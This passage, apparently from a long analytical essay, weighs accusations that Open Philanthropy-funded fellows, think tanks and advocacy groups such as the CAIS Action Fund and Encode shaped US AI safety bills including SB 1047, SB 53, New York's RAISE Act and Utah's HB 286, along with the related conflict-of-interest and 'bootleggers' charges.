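Critics suspected that Open Philanthropy was choosing believers in AI catastrophe and placing them where they could best advance the cause. Zwetsloot denied that Horizon screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or directed fellows to particular offices.

The denial about offices fits the programme's documents. In 2021 fellows had to find their own hosts and received advice on which ones looked promising. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for the 2027 group.

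His denial about screening needs more qualification. Politico found a document, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The organisers had been more explicit in *AMA*, an August 2021 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. The programme's forum account, Technology Policy Fellowship, also posted the application questions, including one about how the applicant's plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

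An applicant could answer that question well without expecting AI to kill anyone. But a funder that asks it will tend to get fellows who share its priorities, at least in the early groups, whether or not anyone calls this screening. Zwetsloot was speaking about Horizon in 2023. By then Horizon ran the selection itself, and the 2022 wording was no longer on its website.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had taken no active role in screening, training or placement even at the start, when Horizon's founders were consulting for it. The founders may well have done the daily work, but Open Philanthropy invited the applications under its own name, and its employee Luke Muehlhauser was the programme officer.

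Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also place technical experts in Congress. The comparison is fair as to how the placements work, and congressional offices clearly wanted such people. According to Open Philanthropy, 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. The main difference, which the organisers acknowledged in 2021, was that they preferred applicants who shared the funder's focus.

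### RAND, CSET and the licensing plan

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on the first fellows. RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He put the April money into a research fund and a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy also lists a $10.5 million grant to RAND in October 2023, for a different purpose from the May grant. If all three grants are separate, RAND received $26 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

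Before RAND, Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and worked in the Biden White House. CSET depended even more heavily on Open Philanthropy. It started with a five-year, $55 million grant from the donor in January 2019 (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*) and received another $42 million in 2021. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harm AI was already doing.

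Politico reported that on 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet.

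RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. It is reasonable to share an unfinished draft in confidence, but this one had already reached 40 people who help write laws, while the public, including anyone who might have argued against it, could not read it. The lack of openness is a fair complaint, but it is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy directed the plan, since the only connection Politico reported is that RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the same month.

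### The conflict-of-interest argument

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest or draft laws that could benefit their backers. Because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he saw the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". Levine replied that neither the funders nor the grantees were acting for financial gain.

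Even if Levine is right about motives, the first part of Stretton's argument stands, because a foundation that wants strict rules on frontier models has an interest in the subject whether or not it would profit from those rules. But applied consistently, Stretton's rule would restrict many fellowships, since donors rarely pay for experts on subjects they do not care about.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected to the intermediaries between the funder and the fellows. He imagined the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for congressional foreign-policy experts through a foundation that looked independent, and called for full disclosure. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune* a few days later, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.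 That word is too strong, because Horizon named its fellows and their employers on its website and Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme publicly. Skaggs's narrower point is better, since a staffer who met a "Horizon fellow" would not learn from the title who was paying.

Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine said the amount was in flux. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on later tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 per cent, all in 2023. Another 58 per cent came through three large charities that pass on individual donors' gifts without having to name the donors, so the share from Moskovitz and Tuna could be higher.

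### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

The sharpest critics in Bordelon's reporting were researchers who study the harm AI already does. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups and independent researchers.

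Cruz repeated the scholars' complaint in 2024, although he wanted fewer rules, not different ones as they did. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he announced an inquiry into four agencies and treated the fellows as agents of large AI companies. His committee had hosted one of the fellows and then hired that person. Investors such as David Sacks saw the network as evidence of an ideological campaign to hold the industry back.

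Payroll records cannot show which of these accounts is correct. Whether a rule protects or burdens big developers depends on what it requires and of whom, and most of the fellows in Politico's article had no identified role in any particular rule.

### Later reports

Politico returned to the subject in December 2023 with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the spread of effective altruists through Washington "an epic infiltration". Several critics asked not to be named because they feared losing money from the same funders. Nancy Connell, who agreed to be named, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy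 grant, in 2016. Connell's account is first-hand and describes how donors can influence research without giving instructions, but it concerns biosecurity rather than AI bills.

The article also quoted Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, who made the same accusation against the critics who focus on present harms, calling them "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists". Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that experts disagreed about catastrophic risk and that people should weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them.

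Politico also reported that month on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also on the Senate Commerce Committee website, Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the AI safety section. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Of the episodes in these reports, this is the clearest case of people at a grant-funded organisation supplying text for federal policy.

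Access did not guarantee success, however. Rounds had two AI staffers paid for by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies, yet he told reporters in December 2023 that he would not significantly slow American developers while Chinese firms advanced quickly. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described an opposing campaign led by IBM and Meta. It quoted Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said AI left him "freaked out", asking for evidence of a specific threat before he would legislate.

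In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted Horizon fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. It focused mainly on the sale of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists want to restrict. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations alone decide what fellows work on. The mix of parties is evidence against a partisan operation, though a donor seeking influence would have good reason to place people with both.

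### Any link to the state bills?

None of this reporting identifies a Horizon fellow who worked on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The fellows worked for federal offices and Washington think tanks, and the policies involved were chip exports, an executive order and licensing, which SB 1047 did not require.

The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund between them lobbied in Washington and Sacramento, and some of the centre's money came from the donor that paid for the fellows. They did not need a Senate fellow to lobby in either place. In February 2024, sixteen days after Wiener introduced the bill, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the centre had registered its first federal lobbyists and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023.

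The executive order may also indirectly link grant-funded staff to the state bills. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 and the RAISE Act use the same number. If RAND's drafts included that threshold, work at a grant-funded think tank influenced the scope of the state bills. But Cruz does not say in his letter who proposed it, and by the time Wiener introduced his bill, anyone could have copied the figure from the published order.

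The fellowships did not bring SB 1047 much visible help from Congress, where eight California members wrote to Newsom opposing it. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported the kind of evidence critics would need to connect the fellows to the bill, such as a draft or an email that passed between a fellow and Wiener's office.

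## Who wrote SB 1047 and the bills that followed

In July 2024 Pirate Wires wrote that the CAIS Action Fund, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, had written the bill "in all but name". Scott Wiener, the bill's author, has dismissed accusations of secret drafting as conspiracy theories. People on both sides have discussed the drafting at length, mostly on podcasts, and their accounts agree more than the public dispute suggests.

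### From salons to an outline

Wiener traces the bill to early 2023. He told Piper (2024), a journalist at Vox, that he began talking with AI engineers and start-up founders in San Francisco, which he represents, and then attended "a series of salons and dinners" where some of the ideas formed. In later interviews he said more of the initiative came from the other guests. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a conversation with the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, he said that people he trusted, some of them at AI laboratories, had asked him to discuss safety and "wanted to explore a policy approach".

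Wiener did not name the people at the salons. *The New York Times*, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many effective altruist readers, described them as "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers". The blog's author, who supported SB 1047, added a story that helps the critics. Someone had asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and heard some months later that he had taken it to heart. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener said the issue came to him "organically" from people in the field, which may be how it felt to him, although someone arranged at least one of the conversations.

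In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an outline in the form of an intent bill, which California legislators can use to publish an idea and collect comments before writing the full text. His office described the contents in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies training the most advanced models, as measured by computing power, would have to disclose how they tested for danger and what they would do if they found it. A reviewing body would check the plans and carry out audits. Companies that failed to take proper precautions would be liable for the damage. Cloud providers would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute. Most of this reappeared in SB 1047 about five months later.

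Wiener's office named one outside organisation it had consulted, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The outline called for "responsible scaling", which means that companies test models as they grow and decide in advance how to respond to warning signs. ARC was promoting that idea to AI companies at the time, so it probably had some influence on the outline. Critics who say the AI safety field shaped the bill from the beginning therefore have a point, although the office credited ARC at this stage, not CAIS.

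Wiener says he then sought objections. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and that the response was so quiet "you could hear a pin drop". He said he also sent a draft of SB 1047, before introducing it, to several people who later opposed it, and that some of them had called it reasonable. He would not name them, so nobody can check this claim. The outline was public, however, and companies had almost five months to object before the full bill appeared.

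### What each sponsor contributed

In May 2024, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode about the bill, that after publishing the outline, Wiener approached the Action Fund and the other two sponsors "to help him really flesh that out". Calvin said the sponsors gave technical advice, and Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones". He said some legislators leave such things to their staff and outside helpers, but Wiener was closely involved in the details.

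Even in Pirate Wires' published correction, Wiener approached CAIS first. This matters to the charge because a group has far more control over a bill it writes and then takes to a legislator than over one a legislator has already outlined before asking for its help.

CAIS contributed technical knowledge. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, posted a detailed explanation of its provisions, and he testified for it at a legislative hearing on 2 July 2024.

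Economic Security California Action usually gets the credit for CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten reported that the group came up with the idea, and guessed that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups. Computer Says Maybe was more cautious when introducing *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, its podcast interview with the group's director, Teri Olle, saying only that she "had a hand in" CalCompute.

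The credit given to Olle's group for CalCompute is hard to reconcile with Calvin's account that the sponsors arrived only after the outline. CalCompute was already in that September 2023 outline, and Wiener's office said then that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either Olle's group did not originate the idea, or at least one sponsor was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin suggested. Olle did champion the cluster. In a February 2024 release, Economic Security California Action (2024) quoted her arguing that people with promising ideas could not afford the computing power to pursue them.

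Encode's contribution is the hardest to identify. When Wiener introduced the bill, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" but did not name a specific provision. Her comment appeared in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, in which Wiener's office named and quoted all three sponsors.

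### How the text changed

The bill kept changing after February 2024. Wiener made the first large amendments for developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers had worried about having to shut down copies they no longer controlled, and about being held responsible for a model that somebody else had substantially retrained. Wiener had limited both duties by the time he spoke to Piper in July.

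Staff of two Assembly committees, Privacy and Judiciary, then worked on the text. According to Calvin in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the Privacy Committee added rules for the outside auditors who would check companies' compliance, and the Appropriations Committee later made them more formal. Anthropic also sent Wiener a letter offering to support the bill if he changed it. His office, the sponsors and committee staff adopted what Calvin called "a good fraction" of the company's requests, some of them in modified form. These were the main changes by late August:

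| Subject | Earlier text | Text after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division in state government | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes some of its functions |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" that a model will not pose a risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risk |
| Statements to the state | Mostly private, with penalties for perjury | Partly public, with redactions and no perjury penalty |
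| Cloud computing prices | Rules on transparency and equal treatment | No such rules |

The change from "assurance" to "care" adopted the reasonable care standard that negligence law already applies to businesses in general. A developer would only have to show that it had behaved sensibly, rather than vouch for the outcome.

Wiener readily gave up the Frontier Model Division. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), another interview with Frazier, he said he was "not wedded to that" and was open to Anthropic's proposal to drop it. Calvin gave California's large budget deficit as another reason to avoid creating a new office.

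The Frontier Model Division was one of SB 1047's most prominent features until Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated, asked Wiener to remove it. Anthropic's is therefore the outside influence easiest to see in the final text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that CAIS wrote the bill and Wiener merely carried it, though it won't reassure critics who regard Anthropic as part of the same network as the sponsors.

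### "In all but name"

In an article mainly about Hendrycks's start-up, Gray Swan, Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill. As evidence, it cited Calvin's description of the sponsors' work and Hendrycks's close knowledge of the provisions. It also quoted Calvin saying that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions, and acknowledged that the disagreement might be "an issue of semantics".

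Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, repeated the phrase in Pirate Wires some weeks later. He wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that CAIS and Hendrycks had "drafted the bill in all but name". He referred readers to Pirate Wires' earlier article for the details, so the two pieces amount to one source for the claim.

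The sponsors probably wrote much of the text. Calvin said they had helped turn an outline into "full, detailed legislation", and it's difficult to see how they could do that without proposing wording. "In all but name" also suggests that Wiener put his name to a bill whose contents others had decided. But he told Piper that he had rejected two stronger measures, a state licence for developers and strict liability, under which they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Calvin said that many people in the AI safety community would have liked such measures.

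Ball's essay also contains evidence against his claim. He wrote that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed stringent rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. If Ball described the proposal correctly, CAIS either failed to get what it wanted on the basic question of which models to cover or never had the power to decide it.

Ball's explanation of why Wiener listened to CAIS is more persuasive. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he argued, lawmakers felt they had to do something about AI, and the AI safety groups were almost the only people who offered proposals. In Washington, Senate leaders then held forums that more than 150 AI leaders attended, along with unions and civil rights groups, and Ball thought the senators came away with more measured views. He saw no such process in Sacramento. Wiener's story about the unanswered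 texts describes much the same situation, except that he blames the industry for not replying. Both could be right, since a legislator who writes a bill with the help of whoever responds will tend to adopt their priorities, even if he invited everyone.

Ball also argued that Wiener had been tied to effective altruism for years through housing policy. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more building. By Ball's count, it had given the movement about $5 million by late 2023. Of that, $500,000 had gone to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021.

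The grants make it likely that Wiener knew of Open Philanthropy and thought well of it. They do not show that anyone there spoke to him about AI, and Ball cited no such conversation. The money went to a group that supported a housing cause Wiener already championed. His housing record had also made him, as Piper put it, one of the tech industry's favourite legislators, but much of that industry fought SB 1047, so agreement on housing evidently did not reliably predict agreement on AI.

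### Sponsored bills in California

Outside groups write many of California's laws. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, studied official bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40 per cent of bills introduced and more than 60 per cent of those that became law. She describes sponsors as people or organisations that write legislation and find a legislator to carry it.

When asked who had written his bill to amend the state's climate law, Assemblyman Ken Cooley said it wasn't him, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. Outside sponsors often write the talking points too, and lead the testimony at hearings. KQED searched more than 20,000 bill analyses from the 2013–14 session and identified 712 sponsored bills. All but four legislators carried at least one. Sponsored bills became law 67 per cent of the time,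 against 43 per cent for bills overall, though sponsors may also be good at picking bills that would have passed anyway. The true number is probably higher, because disclosure is voluntary and, as one former assemblyman told KQED, nobody likes to admit that an outsider wrote the bill.

These figures support the critics' narrow factual claim, because if sponsors in California normally write legislation, it would be surprising if SB 1047's sponsors had written none of it. But the figures also greatly weaken the accusation, since drafting by a sponsor cannot mark a bill as astroturf when it is true of more than half of the state's new laws. Wiener also took more initiative than is usual, publishing an outline first and then, by Calvin's account, going to the sponsors. Kroeger found that legislators rely less on group bills as they gain experience, and Wiener had been in the Senate for seven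 years.

Letting outside groups sponsor bills can be a bad practice even if it is common. Jessica Levinson, who teaches governance ethics at Loyola Law School, told KQED that the public should get as much information as possible about sponsored bills. Wiener partly met that standard by naming the sponsors on the day he introduced SB 1047. He did not name their donors, and California did not require him to.

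### SB 53 and the governor's experts

After the veto, Wiener started again with the parts of SB 1047 he thought least controversial, CalCompute and whistleblower protection. The Senate passed this early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 did not list the CAIS Action Fund, the alleged ghostwriter of SB 1047, among the bill's sponsors.

The rest of SB 53 came largely from the experts Newsom had appointed. Their leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the group included two opponents of his earlier bill and one person more sympathetic to it. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 without endorsing any particular legislation,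 and in July Wiener added its main recommendations to SB 53.

The Assembly's Privacy Committee then made its own changes, which its analyst set out in Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. Developers would have to disclose the capability level at which they considered a model dangerous, and whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The committee exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue. It also wanted outside audits from 2030, citing the experts' advice on independent assessment.

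The final law dropped the audits and set a higher revenue threshold. Wiener told Zeff that he had followed the path the governor laid out in order to reach an agreement. Ball, who by then had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

Critics can still point to personal connections. The Secure AI Project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, according to *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in Dossier, a newsletter hostile to these groups. Neither committee's analysis records who wrote each clause, and the sponsors may have supplied some. But the claim that they dictated the law doesn't explain why it follows a report by experts chosen by the governor who vetoed SB 1047, or why it ended up without the audits that SB 1047's sponsors had fought for.

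### The RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, needed less technical help than most legislators. He has a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning, and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, nearly half of it at the data company Palantir. He described the drafting in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). He wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers, who returned it with "red lines", or marked-up changes. He wrote another version in December and received a second round of edits. He received more after publishing the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June.

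The first draft therefore came before Newsom's veto, although MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* presented the bill as an attempt to revive SB 1047 after its defeat. The bill still clearly drew on SB 1047. The version the magazine saw had the same thresholds for computing power and cost, and also required safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Bores said he had studied the criticism of SB 1047 and thought some of it was in good faith. He left out SB 1047's new oversight board, public computing cluster and shutdown requirement.

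Bores named no advocacy group as a drafter when he described this process to Tech Brew. Encode and the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, supported the bill. Encode had sponsored the Californian bills, so it probably commented on this one too. But New York bills name only legislators, not outside sponsors, so the public has less information about outside involvement than in California. The only outsiders known to have edited the draft are the AI companies, which did so months before the public could read it.

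Opponents mostly attacked the bill's effects. The AI Alliance, an association launched by IBM and Meta, told legislative leaders that the bill's requirements were vague, that developers would be liable for uses they could not control, and that it would in effect block the release of frontier open-source models in the state. These are objections to what Bores wrote, and their merit would be the same if Encode had written all of it.

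Governor Hochul also shaped the final text considerably. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Before signing, Hochul negotiated a cut in the maximum fines to a tenth of those the legislature had passed. She also negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, so part of New York's law derives from the report that Newsom commissioned. She signed the bill on 19 December, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

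### Utah's HB 286

In 2026 critics turned to similar bills in Republican states. Their main example is Utah's HB 286, introduced by Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, including plans to protect children, and shielded employees who reported dangers. Dossier reported that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January 2026 and that he introduced the bill five days later. It concluded that the timing "was not a coincidence."

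The donation is unconfirmed. The only source is a hostile newsletter, but Utah candidates have to disclose their contributions, so anyone can check the claim against Fiefia's filings. Even if Encode made the payment, the five-day gap proves little. Nobody drafts a bill of this kind in less than a week, so Fiefia must have been working on it already. Utah also bars lobbyists and the groups that employ them from giving to legislators during the annual session, which opens in January, so a group that wants to help an ally has good reason to give just before then. We can't tell from the dates whether the gift was a reward for carrying the bill or ordinary support for a politician who already agreed with Encode.

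Dossier's better evidence is the bill's text, which it said Fiefia had modelled "almost word-for-word" on SB 53. HB 286 and SB 53 do share a $500 million revenue threshold. Encode and the Secure AI Project, both sponsors of SB 53, campaigned for the Utah bill, and the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for it. Both groups also registered to lobby on a similar bill in Nebraska. Together, these facts make it quite likely that the groups offered legislators a model bill, as business groups have done in state capitals for decades.

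It doesn't prove they wrote Fiefia's version, since anyone can copy a published law. Bores explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* that he had once copied a Californian law on employees' inventions exactly, because technology companies dislike following different rules in different states, and that the industry supported his bill as a result. Dossier's account of Encode's funding is weaker. It traces the money through the Future of Life Institute to Dustin Moskovitz, but the institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin.

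The White House opposed HB 286 openly. On 12 February its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Dossier, officials also spoke to Fiefia several times and urged him to drop it. If Dossier's account is right, outsiders worked hard on both sides of the bill. The session ended on 6 March without a floor vote.

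### The Stanford Review investigation

In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published a broader claim of coordination. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown in AI development. His account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

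Wang relied on the timing of the two bills and on campaign donations. He noted that Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. Such rankings usually combine gifts from a company's employees with those from its political action committee. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so Lieu or someone else may well have had a text ready. But Lieu had said in 2024 that he wanted evidence of a specific threat before he legislated, and the Hugging Face attack provided it. Obernolte was revising an existing bill. Neither the dates nor the donations identify anyone outside Congress who supplied wording.

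The evidence for a link to the open letter is stronger. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave it organisational support, so the protest by 1,300 employees was not purely spontaneous. But the letter's organisers publicly acknowledged that help, and Encode lists its funders, including Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, on its website.

Wang's evidence about Guidelight's leaders is weaker. Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang pointed out that Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley arrived. Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which Wang counted as a tie to effective altruism because of its founder. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so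 working there is weak evidence that Adler is part of a campaign to slow technology down.

Hedley's career does place him among effective altruists, and people in the same circles often work together. Wang would have evidence about who wrote the bill if he could show that Guidelight or Encode had sent Lieu's office a draft before 23 July, but a list of former employers does not show who wrote it.

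## The charge of writing rules for profit

Critics of the AI safety bills also asked who would profit from them. Marc Andreessen had supplied the argument in June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, using a model from the economics of regulation.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The model comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly regulations and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He explained this by comparison with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, made the moral case for the laws. Bootleggers also liked the laws, because they profited when their legal competition closed for the day.

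In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and protected it from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to tame the big banks but left them bigger. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote*, Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

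Andreessen also stretched the model by writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, but a researcher with a grant to study AI risk gets paid whether or not a bill passes. A salary is a reason to read someone's claims with care, and so is running a venture capital fund that invests in AI start-ups. Andreessen did accept that attacking motives was not enough and that the arguments needed an answer on their merits.

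His firm returned to the theme in September 2025, when its head of government affairs, Collin McCune (2025), criticised SB 1047 and the RAISE Act in *The Precautionary Empire*. McCune wrote that advocacy groups took money from "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition", but did not name any of these corporations.

Better evidence would come from the text of the bills. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its broad purpose, and he listed some signs of their influence: exemptions for existing businesses, tougher standards for newcomers, and requirements to use a particular technology. His best example was a 1977 clean air law that pleased producers of dirty coal by making every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. The equivalent in an AI bill might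 be a licence that only established laboratories could obtain, or a compulsory test that one company sold. Critics would also have to show that the company pushed for the detail it benefited from, since businesses sometimes profit from rules they did not influence.

### Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, seemed to fit the model well. Two weeks after he testified for SB 1047 in July 2024, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced its public launch and its first two AI safety products, Shade and Cygnet.

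Pirate Wires argued that SB 1047 would create customers for Gray Swan, because developers facing the bill's outside audits would want tools to show that their models were safe. If Gray Swan's products became the usual way to do this, Hendrycks would make money and gain influence over what counted as safe. The site added that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, which put it close to regulators there. The contract is also evidence that the company could find customers without the bill.

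Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for audits like those the accounting firm PwC performs, and that these would check whether a developer had done what it claimed without judging whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits.

Pirate Wires answered that a firm like PwC would still need data, which a tool such as Shade could collect, and that developers could include Gray Swan's services in the safety protocols the bill required. The second point is stronger than the argument about audits, because developers would have had to test their models even if the bill had not mentioned auditors. Hendrycks's distinction was also less clear in the bill than in his post. In a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that auditors would measure compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take "reasonable care". An auditor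 could hardly do that without forming some view of the testing.

But the market would have been small. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described the covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist", and only a handful of companies could afford to build one. Pirate Wires also corrected its article, which had originally said that the bill's new state agency could designate the auditors. Without that power, the agency could not have steered business to a favoured firm.

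On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, had not designed its products to meet the bill's audit requirements and would never be a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

After divesting, Hendrycks could no longer profit from the bill through Gray Swan shares. Someone who had backed the bill to get rich would probably not have given them up while it was still moving through the legislature. He may have divested mainly because the controversy was hurting the bill, but that too suggests he cared more about the bill than about the stake. He seems to have kept to the same policy afterwards. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he was advising xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI, a data-labelling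 company, for $12, with no equity in either.

But he held the stake while his organisation was helping with the text and when he testified. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly, so legislators at the hearing could not easily have known about his stake. That complaint is fair, and selling the shares three weeks later does not resolve it. In its statement, the company gave no terms or date for the sale. His co-founders, who made no similar promise, could still have gained from a larger market for safety tools.

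### Sacks against Anthropic

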